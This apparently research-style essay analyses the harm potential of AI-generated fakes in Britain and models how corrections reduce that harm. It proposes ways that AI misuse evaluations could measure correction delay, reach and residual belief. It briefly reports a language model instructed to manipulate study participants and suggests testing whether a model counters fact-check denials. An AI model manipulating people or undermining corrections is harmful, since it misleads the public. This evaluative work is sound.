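*Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) describes how the harm-risk model grew out of 250 false claims, some of which had led to harm while similar-looking ones had not. For the AI study, Full Fact staff gathered evidence on 14 points about each item and used it to answer three questions in order, stopping if the item failed one. Each item also needed a precedent, meaning earlier research in which similar claims had contributed to similar harm.

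One picture from February 2025 seemed to show a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital. Elon Musk, who owns X, shared it, and it got more than 1.7 million views.

1. *Is it substantively false?* Yes, because no such incident took place. A wrong detail would not be enough. A report of a plane crash that names the wrong type of aircraft still leaves readers with an accurate idea of what happened.
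2. *Do enough people believe it?* An attack takes only one believer, and the picture caused outrage and a sense of threat, so some viewers evidently believed it.
3. *Could they act on it, and would they?* False information had played a part in riots across Britain the summer before, so it was reasonable to think that some viewers were able and willing to turn on migrants.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues concluded that the picture could trigger unrest or violence, or serve to justify it. They do not report that it did.

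An AI video of a cruise ship dumping human waste at sea had more than 1.8 million views, so the all-exposure count would rank it just above the hospital fake. But it failed the second question. Thousands of people would have to believe the video and change their behaviour before a cruise company noticed any effect, and the replies were overwhelmingly sceptical.

The second question has exceptions. False claims about someone who has already been through a trauma can damage that person's health even if nobody believes the claims. People also sometimes act on a claim they aren't sure of because they think it is likely enough to be true, as the railway controllers in Lancaster did.

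### Why 66 of the fakes came to little

The reviewers found that 46 of the 112 items (41%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm. The other 66 had little or none, for four reasons.

| Reason | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fake was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | A picture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in American custody, when US forces really had detained him |
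| Acting on it would do no real harm | 19 | A sports car that survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | The cruise ship |
| Believers could not act on it or had no reason to | 6 | A video of Hurricane Melissa, believed mostly by people outside its path |

Only 24 of the 66 dropped out because people saw through them or never took them seriously. Another 19 would have been harmless even if everyone had believed them. The six in the last row are probably an undercount, since an item that failed an earlier question was not assessed on the last one. The reviewers also classed 18 items as narrowly inaccurate, one more than the table shows, and the study does not explain the difference.

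The 46 remaining items had 78 potential consequences between them.

| Who would suffer the harm | Potential consequences |
|---|---|
| One specific person | 1 |
| Individuals in general, such as victims of a scam | 8 |
| A particular group or community | 10 |
| All or a large part of society | 39 |
| Impossible to determine | 20 |

Half of them would affect society as a whole, and most of those involve slow changes in attitudes, such as less trust in the police or more hostility to climate policy. The few clear candidates for direct harm include the hospital picture, an image of vigilantes slashing migrant boats, the Lewis article and a video in which a fake public health expert sold supplements for the menopause. Another was a picture that seemed to show Arsen Ostrovsky, who was injured in the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, smiling while someone applied fake blood. Replies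 included threats and antisemitic abuse, though Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found no evidence that it had affected his health.

### Audience size is a poor guide to harm

Of the 112 items, 22 passed a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for specific harm. If 12 of the 22 were in that group, then the other 10 (45%) could do specific harm, compared with 36 of the 90 less popular items (40%). If 13 were, the share was 41% among both popular and less popular items. Knowing an item's popularity therefore barely helps predict how the reviewers judged it.

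Audience size does matter for some harms. A larger audience makes a harm more likely when it requires one violent person in a million, or a hundred thousand changed votes. Other harms depend on reaching one particular person. In 2000, very few South Africans had heard of the false theory, published by a molecular biologist in an academic journal, that HIV does not cause AIDS. But President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy, with disastrous results. More recently, an AI video about a coup in France led an African leader to contact Emmanuel Macron.

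View counts also leave out people who hear about a fake second-hand. A fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to another party got only about 2,000 views, but the supposed defection came up in the news and at Prime Minister's Questions. Platforms restrict researchers' access to audience data, and nobody can count views in encrypted chats, so the audiences were almost certainly larger than recorded.

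### What the verdicts leave out

Full Fact's staff weighed the topic, the degree of falsity, the audience, how credible people found the claim, whether it had been repeated or fitted a wider narrative, and whether believers could and would act. This evidence does not cover when a correction appeared, who saw it or how much of the fake's influence survived it. Cunliffe-Jones's account of the model does not mention correction timing either. A correction can affect a verdict only indirectly, for instance if people who had already read a denial wrote some of the sceptical replies under a post.

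The figure of 46 is therefore closest to an estimate of how many fakes could do harm if nobody corrected them. It is more selective than the all-exposure count because it takes account of belief and action, but it counts fakes, not people. Two fakes with the same verdict can also need correcting at very different speeds. A denial of the hospital picture has to reach an angry viewer within hours. Another of the 46 was a fake announcement that the government would limit everyone to two flights a year. Its potential harm is that people gradually turn against climate policy, so a denial a week later might work nearly as well as one within hours.

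Several other limits affect how far the 46 can be generalised.

Full Fact chooses which claims to check, favouring those that concern public debate, could affect people's lives, have spread widely or have been flagged by Facebook and Instagram users. It seldom publishes inquiries that reach no clear answer. *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), based on interviews with 23 professional fact-checkers, found that they weigh potential harm when deciding what to check, though usually in an ad hoc way. Harmful items should therefore be more common in the set than among AI fakes in general. But the set contains no fake sexual images of real people, whose victims can suffer severely, and it would miss most rumours that stay in private chats. So 41% is not an estimate of the share of all AI fakes that could do harm, and it's hard to say whether the real share is higher or lower.

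AI's part in making the fakes was often uncertain too. Full Fact's verdict was unequivocal for 33 items and "almost certainly" or similar for 13. For the other 66, it was weaker or gave no likelihood. (This split of 46 and 66 matches the sizes of the two harm groups by coincidence.) A skilled impersonator could have recorded some of the audio. This matters when using the study to judge AI models, because a model doesn't add to the harm if a person could have made the fake as easily without AI.

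Reviewers may also judge the same claim differently. Two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied a six-month trial of the model in 2024. *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, published by CAMRI, the University of Westminster's media research institute, summarises their findings. They thought the model helped fact-checkers concentrate on claims that mattered, but warned that it was hard to apply consistently across people and organisations. For the AI study, which the model's designer led, the team added a second review to check that the evidence met the criteria. The team does not report how often two people working separately reached the same verdict.

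Most importantly, a verdict of "substantive potential" means that the conditions for harm were present, not that anyone observed harm. Nobody has yet tested whether claims with that verdict do more damage than the others, and Cunliffe-Jones lists an independent comparison with real outcomes as a goal for 2026. The 66 supposedly harmless items would be as useful in that test as the 46, because if people had acted on several of them, the model would be missing something.

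### The same story in new versions

Counting fakes one at a time works poorly when they form a series. Thirty of the 112 fakes claimed either that the government was inventing fines and charges or that it was taking away personal freedoms. Many of these played a clip of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, while an imitation of his voice announced a policy that did not exist.

Full Fact's *Revealed* describes the first wave, 10 such videos that Full Fact checked over about two months from late July 2025. Full Fact found 47 posts of them, with 313,666 shares. TikTok banned all 14 accounts that Full Fact reported, but similar videos were appearing again within about a week. By 22 December, according to Full Fact's *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms* (2025), it had checked at least 45 more, including one about a £500 tax on Christmas decorations. Eight accounts alone had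 8.4 million views. The newer claims had about 163,000 shares, fewer than the first ten. But both share totals come from partial samples, and accounts kept disappearing, so the drop doesn't show that exposing the series slowed it down.

One of these stories was about a national curfew. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found it on 39 of 73 TikTok accounts in one network. In a video from 12 October, a fake Starmer said that from 1 November nobody could leave home after 11 pm without official permission. The video got 430,000 views, and a post on X got 760,000. Full Fact published *A nighttime curfew is not being introduced in the UK* (2025) on 22 October, ten days after the video and ten days before the supposed curfew. Judged on its own, the correction was slow but still in time, because nobody had yet had a reason to stay at home.

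Then the story came back with a new date, 1 December. Full Fact checked it again and noted that many commenters seemed to think it was real. The first correction had probably done little to prepare them, because few are likely to have read it, and in the American experiments with fact-checks of political claims, most of the benefit was gone within two weeks.

Old fakes also resurface with new false claims attached. In October 2026, Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) covered an AI clip that had been circulating since 2025 and was now being shared as evidence of Ukrainian military losses. Chatbots can repeat a falsehood even after it has been corrected. In a Full Fact trial, they made 39 major errors about online claims in five months. Some gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, but others kept giving wrong ones.

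People tend to find a statement truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Fazio, Pillai and Patel (2022), in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, tested this outside the laboratory by texting people trivia statements, and found that people believed a statement more the more often they had received it. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a perfect square?*, found the effect even for highly implausible statements, so repetition can make a claim as absurd as a tax on tinsel seem truer.

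These experiments repeated the same sentence, however, while the Starmer videos repeat a theme with a new detail each time. It's plausible that ten fake restrictions make an eleventh easier to believe, but the experiments do not show it. Corrections may also work worst against the theme. A fact-check can show that no curfew is coming and still leave people with the impression that the government would like one. Similarly, in the experiments on the fictional fraud, the beliefs people inferred from the claim outlasted their belief in the claim itself.

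How much the leftovers add up to depends on whether they fade between videos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each fake announcement lowers a viewer's trust in government by 0.10 points on a ten-point scale and that a correction removes 80% of this. After 30 videos, the total loss of trust would be:

| | Every video corrected | No video corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | 0.60 | 3.00 |
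| Half of the loss fades before the next video | 0.04 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the corrected loss is the sum 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 and so on, which never exceeds 0.04. Correcting every video divides the damage by five, while fading divides it by fifteen. An evaluator who knew only the residual share would therefore miss the rate of fading, which matters more.

The evidence suggests that the effects of single fakes fade. Most of the damage from the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes was gone within five days. *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* (Foos and Bischof, 2021), which Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite, provides the best evidence that small influences can accumulate. It examines Merseyside's long boycott of The Sun, a newspaper hostile to the European Union, over its coverage of the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster. Attitudes to the EU became more favourable there than in comparable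 places. But that change came from a boycott lasting decades, and much of what The Sun printed about Europe was slanted opinion. A few months of short videos from anonymous accounts is a much weaker influence.

The study also counts a broader effect that does not depend on any of this. Its model assumes that each of the 94 substantively false items gives the public slightly more reason to distrust information, but nobody measured trust before and after the fakes. If the assumption is right, a correction may not help, because a reader who learns that the Starmer video was fake has one more reason to doubt the next video.

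### The dispute over how much misinformation matters

Researchers disagree about how much harm to expect from online falsehoods. After the 2016 elections, some thought misinformation had the power to change the results. Others then found that it did little beyond giving people false beliefs. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues belong to a third group, who think that particular falsehoods do harm in particular circumstances.

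Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for caution in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature*. They argue that the average person sees little false or inflammatory content, that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe already motivated to look for it, and that recommendation algorithms are not mainly responsible. They also find the evidence too weak to blame social media for broad problems such as polarisation. They think the risk of real-world harm is greatest at the extremes, where people consume the most, and want platforms to concentrate there. They warn that harm may be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is less research.

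Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) take the opposing view in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, a comment in the same volume of *Nature*. They argue that the danger is well documented and that efforts to counter false claims are justified. For example, the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election helped to bring a crowd to the Capitol in January 2021.

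The two sides disagree partly about what to include. A president and sympathetic broadcasters spread the fraud claim, so we can learn a good deal from it about lies from powerful people, but less about anonymous fakes. Budak and colleagues are mostly concerned with what ordinary users see online. An average also hides the cases that worry their critics, such as an attack by one viewer in a million.

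The British results support the cautious side in one respect, because most of the fakes failed one of the three questions even though fact-checkers had thought them worth checking. The hospital picture is harder to reconcile with the view that falsehoods mainly reach a fringe who seek them out, since many of its 1.7 million views came after the platform's owner shared it. The averages that Budak and colleagues reviewed also mostly predate cheap AI video. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. The share would have been 8% a year earlier. These figures measure what fact-checkers work on, and the amount the public sees may not have grown as fast, because people's viewing time is limited.

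Overstating the harm also does harm. In *Negative downstream effects of alarmist disinformation discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) found that alarming messages about disinformation made Americans less satisfied with democracy and more willing to restrict speech. Inflating an estimate to be safe is therefore not necessarily cautious.

Platform data on who saw which falsehood, how often and what they did next could settle much of the dispute. Budak and colleagues ask platforms to work with outside researchers on this, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues want the British government to guarantee researchers access to the data, particularly during elections.

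## A harm estimate that includes the correction

Platforms have not released the data that could settle this dispute, so estimating harm currently means combining values from separate experiments and incidents. Most of the values for correction delay and correction reach come from Community Notes. On misleading health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found a median of six to seven hours before anyone wrote a note, and about as long again before raters reached a verdict. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) gives an average of 15 hours until a note appears, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. At most 20% of viewers would then see the note with the post, about half the 37% implied by Slaughter and colleagues' data. Both percentages cover only posts with a displayed note, and 87.9% of the health notes in *Beyond the Crowd* never got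 enough ratings for a verdict.

The other values come from the experiments on retracted stories and labelled deepfakes, and from the incidents in Lancaster, on the stock market and in Ireland.

| Quantity | Values from the cases | Measured or guessed? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction delay | 20 minutes for the Pentagon picture, a median of 18 hours for Community Notes, over half a day for the Connolly video | Measured, but only up to publication, not up to the moment a viewer saw the correction |
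| Correction reach | 20% to 37% for posts with a displayed note, perhaps 2% for all posts that users questioned | Estimated from views and likes, and unknown for all 112 British fakes |
| Residual share | 0% to 21% for the claims about John, 37% to nearly 80% for labelled deepfakes | Measured in experiments, mostly within minutes |
| Speed of action | Four minutes for the Pentagon sellers, over two days for Irish voters | Timings measured, but each believer's chance of acting is a guess |
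| Spillover | Less trust in media after people learn that an item was fake | Direction measured, cost guessed |

### The four parts of the harm

Suppose the harm consists of acts, such as panic purchases or share sales, that believers commit day by day until they stop believing. A correction divides the harm into four parts:

- *Early acts* happen before the correction arrives. The investors who sold during the Pentagon dip belong here.
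- *Missed viewers' acts* happen later, among people the correction never reaches.
- *Leftover acts* also happen later, among people who saw the correction but whom the falsehood still influences. An example would be a voter who rejects an official over a confession the voter knows to be fake, as some of Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers might.
- *Spillover* covers costs that don't depend on anyone still believing the falsehood, such as the time that engineers spent checking an intact bridge in Lancaster, or the harm when people ignore a genuine warning because the last one was a hoax.

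To put this in symbols, let V be the number of viewers, b the share who believe the falsehood, a the chance that a believer acts on any one day, and T the average number of days that a belief lasts. If no correction ever came, the expected number of acts would be

A = V × b × a × T

Belief fades exponentially in this model, which means that the same fraction of the remaining believers gives up the belief each day. After D days, the share of believers left is e^(−D/T), where e is about 2.718. The share of acts still to come is the same, so call it E. With R for the correction reach, s for the residual share and X for spillover, the harm from a falsehood whose correction arrives after D days is

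H = A × (1 − E) + A × E × (1 − R) + A × E × R × s + X

The four terms follow the order of the list. They simplify to

H = A × [1 − R × (1 − s) × E] + X

The correction prevents a share of acts equal to R × (1 − s) × E, where R is the share of people it reaches, 1 − s is the share of influence it removes, and E is the share of acts still to come. If any of these is close to zero, the correction prevents almost no acts.

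The uncorrected-exposure count keeps only missed viewers' acts, A × E × (1 − R). The all-exposure count is simply A.

H is the harm from a hoax that goes ahead. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying how often a dangerous chain of events begins, the chance that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. The formula above estimates only the last of these.

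### A hoax with a million viewers

In a worked example, 1,000,000 people see a hoax and 10% believe it. Each believer has a 0.1% chance per day of committing a harmful act because of the hoax, and belief lasts 14 days on average. The correction comes after one day, and the hoax keeps 40% of its influence on people who see the correction. These inputs are all assumptions, and the example leaves out spillover at first.

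A = 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.001 × 14 = 1,400 acts

E = e^(−1/14) ≈ 0.931

About 7% of the acts, or 97, therefore happen on the first day, and 1,303 would remain. How many of those happen depends on the correction's reach.

| | Correction reaches 30% | Correction reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Early acts | 97 | 97 |
| Missed viewers' acts | 912 | 65 |
| Leftover acts | 156 | 495 |
| Total | 1,165 | 657 |
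| Uncorrected-exposure count | 912 | 65 |
| All-exposure count | 1,400 | 1,400 |

At 30% reach, the uncorrected-exposure count captures 78% of the estimated harm. At 95% reach, it captures 10%. (People who never see the correction also act on the first day. Adding those acts would raise the count to 980 and 70, which makes little difference.)

The count becomes less accurate as corrections spread because it leaves out all acts by people who see one. Each additional ten percentage points of reach lowers the count by 130 acts but the estimate by only 78, since the newly corrected people still commit 40% of the acts they would have committed. If everyone saw the correction, the count would be zero, but the hoax would still cause 618 acts. A developer relying on this count would therefore underestimate harm most for the hoaxes whose official denials reached the most people.

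The all-exposure count, by contrast, is too high, by 20% at the lower reach and by more than double at the higher one. The choice of method matters little when hardly anyone sees the correction. At a reach of 2%, roughly the figure for questioned posts on X, the estimate is 1,384 acts, compared with 1,277 and 1,400 from the simple counts.

### Changing the assumptions

The 40% residual share is a reasonable middle value, but the experiments support values from 0% to 100%, depending on the claim.

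| Residual share | Total at 30% reach | Total at 95% reach | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,009 | 162 | The claim that John cut down a tree |
| 20% | 1,087 | 409 | The claim that John kicked a dog |
| 40% | 1,165 | 657 | Claims that explain an event, like the paint in the warehouse |
| 60% | 1,244 | 905 | The labelled deepfake of a witness to a hit-and-run |
| 100% | 1,400 | 1,400 | Nancy Pelosi's reputation on the day of the deepfake |

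At 95% reach, the total is 162 acts even if the correction works perfectly on everyone who sees it. That is two and a half times the uncorrected-exposure count, because the early acts happen before the correction arrives. The residual share matters much more when the correction reaches most people. Raising that share from 20% to 60% adds 157 acts at the lower reach and 495 at the higher one.

A single residual share for the whole period is a simplification, because the effect of a correction can also fade. If the share is 40% for the first week after the correction and 60% from then on, the total at 95% reach rises from 657 to 807. The 60% share affects the total more because 61% of the acts remaining when the correction arrives would happen more than a week after it.

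The formula also uses the correction's reach among believers, which may be much lower than its reach among viewers. Suppose all 900,000 people who never believed the hoax see the correction, but only half of the 100,000 believers do. The correction still reaches 95% of viewers, but the total is 1,009 acts. A similar pattern is plausible on X, where people who ask Grok about a post already doubt it.

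How much a fast correction helps depends on how quickly people act on the falsehood. The next table gives the share of all acts that a correction prevents if it reaches 95% of believers and leaves a residual share of 40%. With those values, a correction can prevent at most 57% of acts.

| Average time believers take to stop acting on the hoax | Correction after 1 hour | Correction after 1 day | Correction after 3 days |
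|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 21% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 day | 55% | 21% | 3% |
| 14 days | 57% | 53% | 46% |

The Pentagon picture belongs in the top row or above it, since the sellers acted within minutes. In the 14-day example, correcting the hoax after an hour instead of a day prevents only 53 acts, while raising the correction's reach from 30% to 95% prevents 508. For slow-acting falsehoods, officials would therefore do more good by telling more people than by issuing the denial sooner.

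Spillover can change even that advice. Suppose that one in a thousand people who learn that the hoax was fake later ignores a genuine warning, and that this does as much harm as one of the other acts. At 95% reach, spillover raises the total by 950 to 1,607, which is above the all-exposure count. At 30% reach, it raises the total by 300 to 1,465. Telling more people that the hoax was fake then does more harm than good, as it would at any spillover rate above about 1 in 1,300. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and a genuine emergency may never follow, but the calculation is a reason to measure how corrections affect trust in true messages.

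Some harms need a different calculation. For an act as rare as a violent attack, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one. If the acts in the example were 10,000 times rarer, that chance would be about 6% at 95% reach, while the uncorrected-exposure count would give 0.7%. In Lancaster, the whole cost was spillover and did not depend on how many people believed the picture. Estimating it in advance would require the chance that a report reaches the railway and the cost of an inspection.

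The formula can also compare the two hypothetical models from the beginning, which hoaxers would use for videos (model A) and plain rumours (model B). Assume a one-day delay, 14 days of belief and a 40% residual share. If 100,000 people see model A's video and the correction reaches 90% of them, the video does as much harm as an uncorrected hoax seen by 49,700 people. Model B's rumour is never corrected and has 40,000 viewers, so model A is more dangerous. Model A's estimate is still below the company's limit of 50,000, but by too small a margin to trust. If the residual share were below about 28%, model B would be more dangerous.

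### How evaluations could supply the values

Current tests of AI misuse supply few of these values, but modest changes would help. The Google DeepMind studies are the best place to start. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), about a third of the participants read one-sided information cards, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. All participants then gave their final view and decided whether to back it with an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. Everyone then completed a debriefing with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz.

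A debriefing like this is a kind of correction. Asking participants for their view again afterwards would take little effort and would give a first estimate of the harm that remains. The estimate would probably be too low, because the debriefing includes a compulsory quiz and real fact-checks don't. The method would also work only for real subjects, such as public policies. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds and food supplements in their other studies, and participants who know that a supplement doesn't exist can't sensibly say whether they prefer it.

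Measuring the residual share properly requires the usual three groups, and the corrected group should see a realistic correction. The groups also have to be large. Suppose the falsehood moves people by half a standard deviation and 40% of that effect remains after the correction. With about 370 people per group, roughly the size of the groups in the DeepMind studies, the margin of error on the residual share would be about plus or minus 25 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 2,300 people per group. For a vivid invented story that moves people by two standard deviations, about 150 per group would give the same 10-point margin.

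Some of these participants should answer again a week later, when most of the remaining acts in the example are still to come. This creates an ethical problem, because the uncorrected group would be left with a false belief for a week. Researchers could limit the harm by using claims about fictional people.

The test should record attitudes and actions as well as beliefs, because they can change independently. The fact-check of the Pelosi deepfake lowered belief in the video without repairing Pelosi's reputation. In the health studies by Akbulut and colleagues, a model told to manipulate changed more people's minds about which supplement was better than information cards did, but there was no significant difference in how many people would give up money for a trial or ask to see an adviser. Measuring belief alone would have understated the harm to Pelosi and overstated the harm in the health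 studies.

Simulated campaigns could include a delayed correction. Anthropic's test already includes account bans, and evaluators could add a denial posted at a set time. They could run the same campaign with the denial after an hour, a day and three days, and count how many simulated users had seen the falsehood by then. They could also test whether the model counters the denial, for example by calling it a fake or moving the story to a platform where the denial hasn't appeared. That ability would reduce a correction's reach, and no current score measures it.

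In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built much of what such an estimate needs. Their simulated network has 10,000 ordinary users, played by a language model, and 1,000 accounts that run a campaign. The software logs each exposure that could change a user's attitude. A fixed rule determines how far the attitude moves by multiplying, among other things, how persuasive another model rates the post, how often the user has already seen it and how much the user trusts the source. Olejnik and colleagues compare each campaign with an otherwise identical run without one. Campaigns moved attitudes 0.13 to 0.34 points further on a ten-point scale, but Olejnik and colleagues stress that this is not an estimate of real persuasion.

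The researchers leave moderation and counter-campaigns to future work. If they added a correction, the log would record its delay and reach for every simulated user. It would not show the residual share, because the researchers' rule would set how much a correction affects each user. The same limit applies to any simulation, so developers should measure delay and reach with simulated users and the residual share with real people.

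Language models that simulate people also have built-in opinions. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) had two campaigns argue for and against the same claim in a network of AI agents, with equal budgets that they spent early, late or evenly. The agents' opinions drifted even without a campaign, in some cases enough to account for a sizeable part of the campaigns' apparent effect. After accounting for this drift, opinions tended to move towards the side with better evidence, whichever campaign was pushing. Simulated users may therefore be too easy to correct, as were the AI stand-ins for American adults on whom Guo and colleagues tested their briefing.

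Three features of Nasim and Fay's experiment are worth copying. They ran the network without any campaign for comparison, and they added quiet rounds after the money ran out to see whether a change lasted. They also checked what each campaign had argued, because the agents sometimes failed to argue for their assigned side, especially against established evidence. Without that check, researchers could mistake an agent's failure to argue its side for a successful correction. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares several remedies within one simulated feed of real posts, and it too treats AI agents as a supplement to experiments on people.

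*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests weekly whether models will write posts that support state propaganda. To help choose the claims, a language model supposes that each one is false and rates from 1 to 10 how harmful it would be if a large share of citizens believed it. A claim that the government is about to impose martial law gets a 10. This rating goes further than the all-exposure count because it assumes widespread belief as well as no correction. The benchmark would improve with one more question, about how soon people would act on the claim and how soon someone could disprove it. That would separate a false report about martial law, which a government can deny within the hour, from a story about a secret deal that nobody can check.

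### Comparing with a hoaxer who has no AI

To measure the harm a model adds, an evaluator needs to estimate what the same hoaxer would do without it. Murray and colleagues estimate this baseline in a separate step, before they estimate what AI changes.

Suppose that without AI the hoaxer could make only a crude fake, which would reach 600,000 people and convince 8% of them. With the other inputs as before and a reach of 30%, it would cause about 559 acts, compared with 1,165 for the AI version. AI might also make the attempt more likely. If the hoaxer would go ahead with a probability of 20% without AI and 30% with it, the model adds

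0.30 × 1,165 − 0.20 × 559 ≈ 238 expected acts

A model's refusals also count here, because they lower the 30%. The correction may differ between the two versions. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that experts can identify some AI-generated videos by an invisible watermark, which might shorten the delay, whereas a plain rumour in a private chat has no such mark to detect. An experiment should therefore include groups that see a falsehood people made without AI, with and without the same correction. Spearing and colleagues found that people relied on misinformation from AI and from humans to about the same degree, but they tested text, and a convincing video may be harder to make without AI.

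### Objections to the estimate

Values from experiments may not hold outside them. Participants read every word of a correction, which makes the residual share look smaller than it would be for someone reading on a phone in a queue. They may also treat an invented official as a character in a story, which would make the share look larger. Akbulut and colleagues concede that an online study is far from real life and involves no real harm. In their results, participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a residual share measured on Americans may be wrong for Indians.

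Leaving the residual share out of the calculation does not avoid this problem, because the uncorrected-exposure count in effect sets it to zero and the all-exposure count sets it to 100%. A rough figure from a similar kind of claim is likely to be closer than either, and an evaluator can run the estimate with a low and a high value. The objection does hold for the chance that a believer acts, because signing a petition in a paid study is weak evidence of who would join a riot.

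A second objection is that a formula with more terms lets people hide more guesses. A company that wanted its model to pass could pick a residual share of 20% where 60% was just as defensible. In the example with 95% reach, that would more than halve the estimate, from 905 acts to 409. Changing one input at a time in the example with 30% reach shows which guesses affect the estimate most.

| Input | Values tried | Total acts (1,165 in the example) |
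|---|---|---|
| Chance per day that a believer acts | 0.01% to 1% | 117 to 11,654 |
| Average duration of belief | 5 to 30 days | 426 to 2,478 |
| Share of viewers who believe | 5% to 20% | 583 to 2,331 |
| Correction reach | 10% to 90% | 1,322 down to 696 |
| Residual share | 0% to 70% | 1,009 to 1,283 |
| Correction delay | 1 hour to 3 days | 1,149 to 1,197 |

The three inputs that matter most are unrelated to corrections, and anyone who turned a simple count into a number of harmful acts would have to guess them too. The chance of acting and the share who believe cancel out when the estimate is compared with the simple counts, so they don't affect the finding that the uncorrected-exposure count misses 90% of the harm at 95% reach. They do affect the totals, so a figure such as 1,165 looks far more precise than it is. The formula is therefore safer for comparing corrections than for deciding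 whether one hoax crosses a fixed limit.

Murray and colleagues have a procedure that makes guesses harder to hide. Several experts each give a most likely value and a range for every input, explain their reasons, discuss them and then estimate again. A computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a spread of possible harms and show which input contributes most to it. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates rare, extreme outcomes, and they don't claim that it suits diffuse harms that build up through a chain of effects. That second limit is serious here because the largest group of potential consequences that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found, 39 in all, could affect much or all of society, mostly through slow changes in attitude. A formula that counts individual acts fits those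 consequences badly.

Finally, a simple count is easier to audit, because an outsider can check how many people saw a post but not how much of their fear remained after a denial. This is a clear advantage of the all-exposure count, but less so of the uncorrected-exposure count, because somebody has to decide what counts as a correction. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, posts that later displayed a note already had 70 disputing replies on average by the time contributors typically wrote the first note. If one of those replies counts as a correction, almost nobody is uncorrected, but if only a displayed note counts, most viewers are.

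An evaluator can sometimes avoid the formula by working out both simple counts first. If spillover is small, the estimate lies between them, so when both fall on the same side of a company's limit, the formula can't change the verdict. For model B, both counts are 40,000 and the limit is 50,000, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate the residual share. Model A's counts are 10,000 and 100,000, on opposite sides of the limit, so the evaluator has to estimate the delay, the reach and the residual share and publish the range for each.
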